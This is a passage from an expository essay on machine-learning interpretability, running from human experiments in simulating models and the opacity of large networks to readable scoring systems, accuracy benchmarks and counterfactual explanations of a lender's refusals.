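The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. People saw the tree drawn as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much as the lender's formula does, they filled in a worksheet for the arithmetic. Each of the network's three hidden nodes calculates a weighted sum and passes the result on, so people filled in a similar worksheet for every node. All three models were trained on invented data simple enough for each to classify perfectly.

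| Right answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Network with three hidden nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model on the original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Giving the output for the changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

The table covers the 930 responses for each model that the researchers counted as confident. Its percentages make people look better at this than they were, because half of the correct answers were "yes" and guessing would get 50 per cent right. If k is the share of people who could run the tree, and everyone else guessed, then

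k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.77

which makes k about 54 per cent. The same calculation gives about 27 per cent for the logistic regression and 20 per cent for the network. It treats every arithmetical slip as a guess, so it is rough, but it suggests that most people could not reliably work through a weighted sum even with a worksheet. The lender's formula is probably easier than the ones in the experiment, since it has only three inputs and small whole numbers.

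People's accuracy with logistic regression and with the network did not differ statistically significantly on the original input, but it did on the changed one, where they did no better than chance with the network. Slack and colleagues suggest that the two models were about equally easy to run because their worksheets were so similar. A worksheet can get someone to the right answer without giving them much idea of how the model works, which becomes obvious when the input changes and there is no worksheet to fill in.

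With all three models, people took longer when there were more operations. Their accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but only for decision trees, a restriction the paper's abstract leaves out. The operation counts for the other two models may have varied too little to show a trend. They also didn't overlap, so nobody can tell whether the network was harder because it needed more operations or because it was a network. The experiment therefore supports using the count to compare one tree with another, but gives much weaker support for using it to compare a tree with a network.

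*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on similar questions, with 340 people. A small neural network classified wines or mushrooms from six measurements, and participants predicted its answers using a decision tree, a set of weights, or a mixture of the two. These simplified stand-ins agreed with the network in 90 per cent of cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored 90 per cent.

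People who could see the tree correctly predicted 79 per cent of the answers about mushrooms and 75 per cent of those about wine. When they had to remember the tree, they got 64 per cent right for both. Seeing the weights rather than remembering them made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to absorb, but people who could see the weights got only 66 per cent of the mushroom answers right, so they may not have been using them very effectively.

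Making the explanations more complex had no significant effect either. The larger trees were three questions deep instead of two, and the larger sets of weights had six numbers instead of three. This is weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter, because the range was narrow and the researchers had excluded 300 other people who failed a comprehension test.

To cope with the arithmetic, many of the 24 students interviewed ignored small contributions and roughly compared the large ones, while others noted only whether each measurement counted for or against an answer. These shortcuts work in clear cases but fail when the total is close to zero, which is where one student found it hard to decide.

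People do much better when the question is easier. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read equations and simplified rules for predicting loan outcomes and fraud, then said how a stated condition affected the prediction. For each of the four forms tested, between 92 and 100 per cent of responses were correct. People found some forms easier than others, and professionals disagreed about which was most practical. Those who worked in finance or risk most often chose a rule based on directions, while AI researchers usually chose forms that award points. Knowing that a missed payment lowers the score is useful to an applicant, but it is much easier than working out whether the lender will approve the loan.

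Most of these experiments measure understanding by correct prediction. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that this assumes people can't beat chance without having learned something about the rule, at least when they can't rely on prior knowledge. That seems reasonable, but prediction is only one part of understanding, and the worksheets show that people can sometimes predict an output by following instructions.

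### What slows people down

An operation count treats every step as equally hard. Two studies by largely the same researchers, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), measured which kinds of complexity slowed people down the most. Both used lists of if-then rules about what to feed aliens or how to treat their illnesses.

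They varied the length of the list, the number of times a condition appeared in it, and the number of new concepts. In one example, the rules defined "windy" as meaning that the alien was checking the news or coughing, and a later line settled what to feed the alien on a windy weekend. A reader had to work out first whether it was windy and then what followed. The researchers estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

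| Change to the rules | 2018, checking a recommendation | 2019, three kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | 11.8 to 15.3 fewer | 7.9 to 13.0 fewer |

The last row shows that people were faster with longer lines that repeated "checking the news or coughing" than with rules that defined "windy" once and then used the word. The researchers had expected the opposite. In 2018, people also found the longer lines easier to follow.

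This seems to conflict with a famous idea about memory. Both papers cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be a *chunk*, a group of things treated as a unit. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as the three chunks CIA, FBI and NSA. Naming a concept ought to help in the same way.

But CIA is a useful chunk only for someone who already knows the abbreviation. Readers have to learn that "windy" means coughing, and it may be worse than a meaningless word because they also have to ignore its normal meaning. Lage and colleagues mention earlier work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. They also suggest a simpler reason for their own result, which is that definitions make a list harder to scan. Either way, dividing a model into named parts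 doesn't automatically make it easier to follow.

Some evidence suggests a limit close to Miller's for explanations of image classifiers. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues found people were most accurate when an explanation contained at most eight concepts. The most common preference was for fewer than 16, and the researchers recommended at most 32. The similarity to Miller's seven could be a coincidence, since people who can look back at a list don't have to keep all of it in mind.

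Complexity slowed people down in the experiments with aliens but had little effect on their accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions. The exclusions left 452 of 600 people in 2018 and 367 of 900 in 2019. The longest lists also had only ten lines, not counting any definitions. In a task closer to ordinary life, predicting a model's estimates of house prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that larger models were harder to predict accurately.

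"What if" questions were hard even for the people who passed. In the 2019 study, these questions took people between 9 and 21 seconds longer than running the rules on one input, and people got more of them wrong. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that people struggled with them. When people had to change one measurement so that the network would classify a wine differently, they succeeded 44 per cent of the time with weights and 27 per cent with a tree. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change is asking a "what if" question, and the lender would do better to rerun the model and give the answer than to leave the applicant to work it out from the model.

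### Learning more without feeling it

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested more directly whether seeing inside a model helps people. Their model was linear, the type most people consider the easiest to read. It used 15 facts about an applicant to a master's programme to recommend anything from a strong rejection to a strong acceptance.

Some of the 199 participants saw a bar chart of how the weighted facts added up to the recommendation, and others saw only the facts and the recommendation. In each group, some people could change an applicant's details and see the result, while the rest could only browse a fixed set of applicants. A control group got a list of the facts the model considered. Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. In some questions, the researchers hid the names of the facts so that people couldn't answer from their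 existing beliefs about admissions.

| | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 |
| Fixed examples, workings hidden | 5.2 |
| Fixed examples, workings visible | 6.0 |
| Changeable details, workings hidden | 6.9 |
| Changeable details, workings visible | 7.5 |

Seeing the model's workings raised the number of correct answers by about one, and being able to experiment with the model raised it by about two. Experimenting took people nearly five minutes longer. Even the most successful group missed more than a third of the questions, even though the model had only one weighted sum and nothing was hidden except a few names.

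Seeing the workings in the chart had no significant effect on how well people felt they understood the model, while experimenting raised their rating of their own understanding by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have made people more aware of how complex the model was, or that the extra mental effort lowered their confidence. Neither kind of help changed how much people trusted the model. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision at all, which a better chart would not change.

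Anyone who chose between these displays by asking users whether they understood would have concluded that showing the workings was useless. The experiment also found that people without technical training learned more from trying out changes on a model with its workings hidden than from looking at the workings without being able to change anything. Access to the inside of a model may therefore not always be worth more than access to its inputs and outputs.

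### From six operations to sixty billion

The lender's formula needs six operations, and a clerk could work through the 500 trees for one applicant in about seven hours. The clerk would make mistakes, and if one comparison in a hundred went wrong, about 48 of the 500 trees would send the application down a wrong branch. Many of those trees would still give the right vote, so the mistakes would change the result only if the vote was close. In a neural network, by contrast, each layer's results are the inputs to the next, so a mistake in an early layer can affect everything after it.

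Networks are also vastly larger. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and engineers call these the active ones. A model with 30 billion active parameters performs about 60 billion operations per token. A person who did one operation every second, without ever sleeping, would need

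60,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 seconds in a year ≈ 1,900 years

to produce one token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 for anyone to download, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active. One token would take a person about 2,000 years, and a reply of 300 tokens about 600,000. Just reading out all the parameters once, at one per second, would take nearly 32,000 years.

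If anything, these figures are too low. Counting two operations per parameter leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. One operation per second is also fast for mental arithmetic, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues allow two seconds for a calculation with two-digit numbers.

People couldn't go through all the data such models learn from either. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculates that one person would need over 40 years of eight-hour days to check the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a common training set for image classifiers. A thousand people working eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

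The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a program is opaque to people in practice if checking it step by step takes longer than a human life, even though each step is clear. Ten thousand people sharing the work, each doing one operation per second, could produce a token in about ten weeks if they never stopped and could exchange results instantly. They would get the same token as the computer, but none of them would know why the model produced it. Creel adds that even people who can check every step may not understand how the steps work together.

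### Many calculations and tangled ones

One sentence can describe many operations of the same kind, such as those in the part of a network that detects edges. A model can also be manageable if each fact affects the result separately. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes models that take a lot of computing but remain *decomposable*, because each fact's effect is a curve that a person can look at on its own. If a lender's model uses twenty yes-or-no facts in this way, a reader has to learn twenty effects. If the effect of each fact can also depend on one other fact at a time, the reader has to consider 190 pairs as well. If it can depend on all the others in any way, the reader may need a separate answer for each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of facts.

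Even then, there may be a short description. For example, a staircase light might have twenty switches, and flipping any of them turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on. Nobody could describe the effect of one switch by itself, because it depends on the positions of all the others. But the rule "the light is on if an odd number of switches are up" covers all 1,048,576 combinations. Readers get lost when there are many dependencies and no pattern that anyone can find. The 500 trees seem to be like this, since each tree has its own questions and thresholds, but it is hard to prove that no simple pattern exists.

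In physics, a system with vastly more parts can in some ways be easier to understand. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence by reading it. Yet a thermometer summarises an enormous number of molecules in one figure. Sarkar makes a related point about the equations for fluid flow, which work well although they ignore individual particles. By contrast, Sarkar notes, three bodies that attract each other by gravity obey one short law, but there is no general solution for their positions, so people have to calculate their paths step by step.

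Computers face a similar problem when they generate explanations. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines *ensembles*, which combine the outputs of several models, as the lender's 500 trees do. If an ensemble contains only a few decision trees, a computer can find several kinds of explanation for its decisions efficiently. Using fewer models doesn't help in the same way if they are linear, so a few formulas combined, each as plain as the lender's, can be harder to explain than a few trees. "Efficiently" here refers to how running time grows with the size of the problem, so a person might still be unable to follow an ensemble that a computer can explain efficiently.

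Sarkar argues that people can take in only so much, so an explanation has to compress a large model more than a small one and loses more detail. This is true of any explanation of fixed length, but the loss matters only if someone needs the detail. To find out whether large networks have anything like a temperature, a short description that holds for most of what they do, researchers have to study the networks' internal parts, because counting operations can't show this.

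### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys defines epistemic opacity relative to a particular person and time. It concerns only the "epistemically relevant" elements of a process, roughly those that matter for justifying the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all these elements.

Under this definition, a model may be opaque to an applicant but not to an engineer, or opaque to an engineer in January but not in June. It can also become less opaque if fewer of its calculations turn out to matter, even if no one learns more about the individual calculations. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to check and another finds too trivial to count. Similarly, the separate multiplications in part of a network may be trivial to someone who knows that this part detects edges. A person would need 2,000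 years to follow Kimi K2's calculation of one token, but this makes the model essentially opaque only if all those operations are relevant to what the person wants to know.

San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. People can reduce it by learning more or by replacing a process with one that is easier to follow, though their abilities may limit how far they can reduce it. Beisbart (2021) roughly describes opacity as difficulty in accessing a system's workings, and difficulty also varies from person to person. A developer who tells a regulator "we understand our model" could therefore be right about the engineers, while the loan officers who use the model understand very little of it.

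What a person needs to know can also differ in kind. Creel distinguishes three sorts of transparency:

- *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, in the sense of the general rules that turn its inputs into outputs.
- *Structural* transparency is knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the machine and the data involved.

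Someone can have one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Cosmologists knew what calculation two standard software packages were meant to perform, but found coding errors only when they compared the results. In telescopes carried high into the atmosphere by balloons, cosmic rays can change stored data, and reading the program would not reveal this. An engineer can read a deep neural network's code and, if the network is small enough, trace how every artificial neuron responds to a picture. The engineer may still not know what general procedure the network has learned for classifying pictures, and so lack functional transparency.

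Creel's distinction helps clarify what Winter and colleagues mean when they call every trained model a white box. Tracing each operation down to the last bit gives an engineer run transparency and much of structural transparency, but not functional transparency, which a regulator needs to say how a lender treats people in general. Creel also objects to calling a whole program transparent just because someone can follow one route through it, since the easiest route might lead straight to an error message.

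Creel disagrees with Humphreys's earlier advice to stop insisting on transparency for computations that people can't follow. Creel argues that each kind of transparency is useful for something, so it is worth getting the kind a task requires, even when complete transparency is impossible. This seems right for the lender. An engineer who suspects that a damaged file caused a refusal needs to know what happened in that run and can ignore what the trees do in general.

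### Learning from a model that nobody understands

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan considers scientists who use a model to understand something else, such as a disease. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to their understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, rather than the model's complexity.

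Sullivan compares two deep neural networks that are both too complex to follow. The first classifies pictures of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to what they understand. The second predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Scientists have little independent evidence that facial structure is connected to sexual orientation, so this network provides little understanding even if its predictions are often correct.

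Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's claim holds for a weak kind of understanding but not for the kind that involves being able to explain something. Their reply is convincing for skin lesions. A network that reliably recognises cancer gives doctors more reason to believe that pictures contain the information needed to identify it. But the network does little to explain how one lesion differs from another unless doctors can find out which features of the pictures it uses.

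Sullivan's argument also offers less to an applicant than to a scientist. A lender that wants to know why borrowers stop repaying might learn something from the 500 trees without following them, if there is good evidence that the facts the trees use are connected to repayment. But the applicant wants to understand a refusal that the trees themselves produced. That requires understanding the model, so its complexity is a direct obstacle.

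### Proofs that people can check but not grasp

Mathematicians have long discussed the difference between verifying something and understanding it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, relying on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In principle, anyone could print out such a calculation and go through it line by line, but Creel notes that this could take more than a lifetime for a long enough program.

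In the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy over this proof mostly to mathematicians' desire for a proof that people could understand, and thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. The computer's work had not met that desire. Programs called proof assistants can now check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, which makes mistakes much less likely but doesn't make the proof easier to understand.

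Checking every step is more useful in mathematics than it is to the lender. If each step of a proof is valid, the theorem is true, and someone who only needs to rely on it can stop there. A lender who checks every comparison in the 500 trees can confirm that the computer ran them properly, but the applicant might still have repaid the loan.

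## Can models small enough to follow do the work?

If the lender replaced the 500 trees with a formula, it would still refuse some people who would have repaid, but anyone could see how it treats borrowers in general. Rudin recommends such readable models for important decisions. Whether this is good advice depends on how accurate the models are and whether people make better decisions with them.

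### Building a score that fits on a card

A *scoring system* assigns whole-number points to a few facts about a person and adds up the points. Medicine has dozens of these systems. According to *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019), panels of clinicians created most of them by agreeing on the points.

A computer can choose the points from past cases instead. SLIM, the method in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (2013), looks for the points that make

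share of past cases misjudged + C × number of facts used

as small as possible. Each fact can earn only a whole number of points within some limit, say from −5 to 5. C is the price of using another fact. If C is 0.01, a fact gets onto the card only if it prevents mistakes in more than 1 per cent of cases. With 20 candidate facts there are 11²⁰ possible cards, or about 670 billion billion. A solver therefore rules out large groups of cards at once, by proving that none of them can beat the best card found so far.

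A later version, RiskSLIM, estimates probabilities. Rudin reprints a card that it produced for the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested again:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 more |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), which gives 27 per cent for a score of 0, 50 per cent for 1 and 73 per cent for 2. Someone who leaves prison at 24 with three prior arrests, none for violating an ordinance, scores 2. Someone with the same record who leaves at 25 scores 1. A defence lawyer could see in seconds that the one-year difference in age lowers the predicted risk from 73 to 50 per cent.

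Many scores come from rounding the weights in an ordinary formula. *Man and machine* (2026) says this seems to be the origin of the PSA, a nine-factor score that US courts use. Rounding can discard useful facts. For example, three facts that each deserve 0.4 points all round to zero, although together they are worth 1.2 points. RiskSLIM avoids this by considering only whole numbers from the start. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes a method that rescales the points before rounding, so 0.4 could become 1 if the user divides the total by 2.5 at the end. This method did better than RiskSLIM on six datasets.

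Having few possible cards also limits how far a card can fit past cases by luck. If there are K possible cards and N past cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ error on past cases + √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

With 11²⁰ cards, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.05. So even the luckiest card is unlikely to do more than about 5 percentage points worse on new cases than on the old ones, provided the new cases resemble the old. The lender could get a tighter estimate by holding back some cases for testing, but the formula helps to explain why small models seldom do much worse on new cases.

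### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this effect to argue for simple models. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models in a class that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. A larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model.

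Suppose the weights that best fit the lender's records are 2.13 for income, −2.87 for missed payments and 0.94 for years in the job, and that a formula does almost as well if each of its weights is within 0.2 of these. The set of formulas that do almost as well then includes the lender's original formula, with weights of 2, −3 and 1. The set would contain no whole-number formula if the weights had to be within 0.05, but it would always contain one if they could differ by up to 0.5, whatever the best weights were. The general argument replaces whole-number formulas with any class of simple functions that includes a close match for every complicated one.

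Noise makes the set large. Two borrowers can submit identical applications, and then one repays while the other loses their job. No model can tell them apart, so many models end up with similar error rates. Rudin restates the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) and concludes that accuracy and simplicity don't conflict as long as there is enough noise and the simpler functions can represent the complex ones well enough.

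The argument depends heavily on the second condition. No weighted sum of twenty switches comes close to predicting the staircase light, however noisy the records are. Nobody can know in advance whether loan repayment is more like a weighted sum or the light, so the argument gives the lender a reason to look for a simple model but no guarantee of finding one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers the rule of thumb that if several very different kinds of algorithm all perform about the same, a simple model probably can too.

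### What readable models cost in accuracy

Predicting rearrest seems to be a case where the rule of thumb works. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports a logistic regression that used only a defendant's age and number of prior crimes. It was trained on 6,214 of the COMPAS cases and had an AUC of 0.72 on 1,000 others. The *AUC* is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who was rearrested above a randomly chosen person who wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5. *tensorFM* (2026) found that models of low complexity matched or beat the alternatives on COMPAS data.

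In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to explain a black-box model of loan repayment. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared seven kinds of model on two public-policy problems: finding pupils likely to fail, and finding houses worth at least $645,000 so that tax assessors could inspect them. The best opaque model was right 89 per cent of the time on each problem, and the best readable one 88 per cent. But assessors can visit only a quarter of the houses, so it matters more which houses the model ranks highest. The opaque model led by 7 points on one measure of this, precision, and by 3 points on another, the share of all the expensive houses that made it into the top quarter. Those 3 points amount to about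 160 of the roughly 5,400 expensive houses in the data.

Broader comparisons are less kind to readable models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public ranking based on 51 datasets, which they picked by hand from 1,053. The ratings work as in chess. A method that leads another by 400 points should win about ten times for every loss, and a standard random forest has a fixed rating of 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings of 99 methods at the end of October 2026, including these:

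| Method | All datasets | Classification only | Predicting amounts only | Average reduction in error from switching to the best method for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (large pretrained network) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4% |
| CatBoost (many trees) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine (readable) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 21% |
| Standard random forest (many trees) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28% |
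| Linear model (readable) | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 34% |

The *explainable boosting machine* draws a curve for the effect of each fact, and sometimes a map for a pair of facts, then adds up the results. It easily beats a standard random forest, which is roughly what the lender's 500 trees are. On classification problems, such as predicting whether someone will repay, it would lose to CatBoost, a better way of combining trees, about 64 per cent of the time. It would lose to Kumo-Tabular about 97 per cent of the time.

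These ratings measure how often a method wins, and the last column better shows the margin. If the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.80 on a problem, a 21 per cent reduction in error would raise it to about 0.84. This gain is modest for one applicant but could be worth a lot of money to a bank. The figures for CatBoost and the two readable methods come from averaging several versions of each, which makes a readable model somewhat harder to read. Without this averaging, the explainable boosting machine rates 1,220.

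Rudin made the case for readable models in 2018, before the methods now at the top of the table existed. These methods are networks that developers train on huge numbers of data tables, most of them artificial. A lender then supplies the records of its past borrowers along with a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes another such network, with a rating of 1,866. These networks are even harder to follow than the 500 trees, because each prediction is a new calculation over all the past borrowers. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) is an attempt to make them readable by linking each prediction to particular past cases.

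The ranking may exaggerate how much this matters for courts. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets that raise obvious ethical concerns, probably including those used to predict rearrest, and such data may be too noisy for the new networks to gain much accuracy. But if a regulator adopted Rudin's rule and took "equally accurate" literally, the rule would now forbid very little, because on most problems some opaque model will be at least slightly more accurate. For the rule to have much effect, the regulator would have to specify how much accuracy a lender must give up.

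The loss in performance also depends on which readable model the lender tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets with a score that runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, a decision tree 0.93 and the best opaque model 0.97. Across all seven, the better of the two readable models scored between 0.015 and 0.19 below the best opaque model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found no stable ranking among readable methods for classification, so a lender has to try several.

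Models in this category are meant to be readable, but Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the curves and maps of the most accurate ones are so jagged that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against what experts know. His example of bicycle hire shows why people use them anyway. A linear model's typical error was 142 bicycles. Using one curve per fact reduced it to 100, and adding maps for pairs of facts reduced it to 49, presumably because the effect of the hour depends on things like whether it is a working day. Koike's alternative uses 15 maps, each with a single smooth hill or valley, and had an error of 66. For predicting diabetes, however, the jagged maps were barely more accurate than the linear model, with an AUC of 0.831 compared with 0.825.

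### Pictures and open-ended language

The data for all these problems come in tables whose columns mean something. A 200 by 200 pixel photograph is also a table of numbers, but a dark pixel 17,204 is no evidence of a dog, and whatever it does suggest changes if the dog moves slightly. Nobody has built a scorecard or a small tree that recognises ordinary photographs anywhere near as well as a deep network. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally do best where data is plentiful, and that additive models lose accuracy where many features interact, as pixels do.

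For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of known examples, so it can identify a bird by its beak's similarity to one in an example. People can follow this last step, but the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are as hard to follow as those in any other network.

The gap is even wider for open-ended language. A scorecard could sort complaints into "urgent" and "not urgent" by counting certain words, but it couldn't reply to them. A reply is a long series of choices among tens of thousands of possible tokens, and each choice depends on everything before it. Rudin's proposal is therefore little use to anyone who wants a system that writes or converses.

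### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

A readable model may not help the person using it, even when it is accurate enough. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same prediction from the model. Some people learned that the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others learned that it used all eight facts. Within each group, some saw the weight the model gave each fact and the rest did not. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate.

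People who could see the two-fact model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. They did not follow the model more closely than other participants did, though doing so would have made their own answers more accurate. On ordinary flats, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its answer.

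Surprisingly, when the model badly overpriced a flat, people who could see its weights corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.5 million. People who could see the weights of the two-fact model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million for that flat.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people worse at correcting large mistakes when they saw the workings? |
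|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the oddest flat |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes, for the oddest flat |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction, and half the people got a warning about odd flats | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that people stuck close to their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who saw the weights correctly guessed high, while the others wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout and guessed lower. But the harm persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess. The other explanation is information overload, in which people busy with the weights paid less attention to the flat. This fits better, because a message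 pointing out the unusual layout removed the difference. It also fits the finding that people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model, worse even than those who saw none. Still, the researchers didn't measure where anyone was looking, so overload remains an inference.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the harm appeared only on a few very unusual flats. A loan officer who used the same formula every day might stop being distracted by it. But the result counts against Rudin's argument that a judge who can read a model will notice what it leaves out. The two-fact model ignored the number of bedrooms, which was what made three bathrooms absurd, and being able to see this omission did not help people.

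Better presentation may solve much of the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. They tested the warning directly, and their third experiment gives some support to asking for estimates first. They did not test showing the workings only on request.

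### Are readable models easier to explain?

Bell and colleagues studied a similar question with people who had more relevant work experience, 168 in education and 168 in property. Each person used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one opaque model (a random forest). Some also saw a SHAP chart with the random forest, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a particular prediction. People had to predict the model's output for one pupil or house, then name the fact that most influenced the model's predictions overall.

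There was no statistically significant difference between readable and opaque models on either task, and people found the readable ones more confusing. They had particular trouble with the tree. When people had to name its most important fact for house prices, their 76 answers split almost evenly between three candidates, and many people picked whatever was at the top of the diagram. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 people gave the same answer.

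This is weaker evidence against readable models than it sounds. Bell and colleagues gave everyone a short summary of which facts mattered most, including people who used the opaque model, so the experiment only tested whether adding a diagram or a formula to that summary helped. It didn't. Someone had to extract the summary from the random forest, and users had to take it on trust. Each person also did each task only once per model, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Bell and colleagues admit that the second task confused some people, who named the fact that mattered most for the particular pupil or house they were shown.

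They recommend training users in basic ideas such as the importance of a feature. Their data offer some support for this, since people who said they weren't confused did best when they had more information. But those people may just have been better at the task to begin with, and the experiment didn't train anyone.

A stronger reply is that readable models are worth having even if their everyday users gain nothing from reading them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that policymakers may want to make sure that a model used in court doesn't rely on race, and that engineers find faults more easily when they can see the workings. In their own study, they knew how to make the model fail because they had read its weights and seen that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, which is obviously too much in a tiny flat. They found no suitable example in the sales records and had to invent the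 three-bathroom flat, so a test on past sales might never have exposed the fault.

An auditor might have an afternoon to study a formula, while a loan officer has five minutes for each application. The lender could give the auditor every weight and show the officer only the score, with a warning when an application is unusual.

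## Is a short reason for one decision true to the model?

Applicants rarely see a model's weights or even their own score, and at best they get a reason for the decision. Under the lender's original formula, the applicant with an income of 40,000, two missed payments and one year in the job scored 3 and needed 5. Any one of three changes would have led to approval: one fewer missed payment, another 10,000 of income, or two more years in the job. The lender could truthfully give any of these as the reason in the letter, but each leaves out the rest of the formula. An applicant who hears only about the missed payment can't tell that a pay rise would also have been enough.

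Anyone can find such reasons for a formula this simple by trying out numbers. For the 500 trees or a neural network, a program has to find them, and the main methods answer different questions about the same refusal.

### Three ways to explain one refusal

A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. A program can find one in four steps:

1. Take the applicant's details and the outcome the applicant wanted.
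2. Generate altered versions of the application, leaving out impossible changes such as a lower age.
3. Run the model on each version.
4. Report the version closest to the original that gets the wanted outcome.

Someone has to decide what "closest" means. Suppose 10,000 of income, one missed payment and one year in the job each count as one step. The model would then approve the application after a one-step change in either income or missed payments, or a two-step change in time in the job. A lender that thinks nobody can undo a missed payment might leave it out of the search and mention only income. The answer is true of the model either way, because the program has run the model on the altered application.

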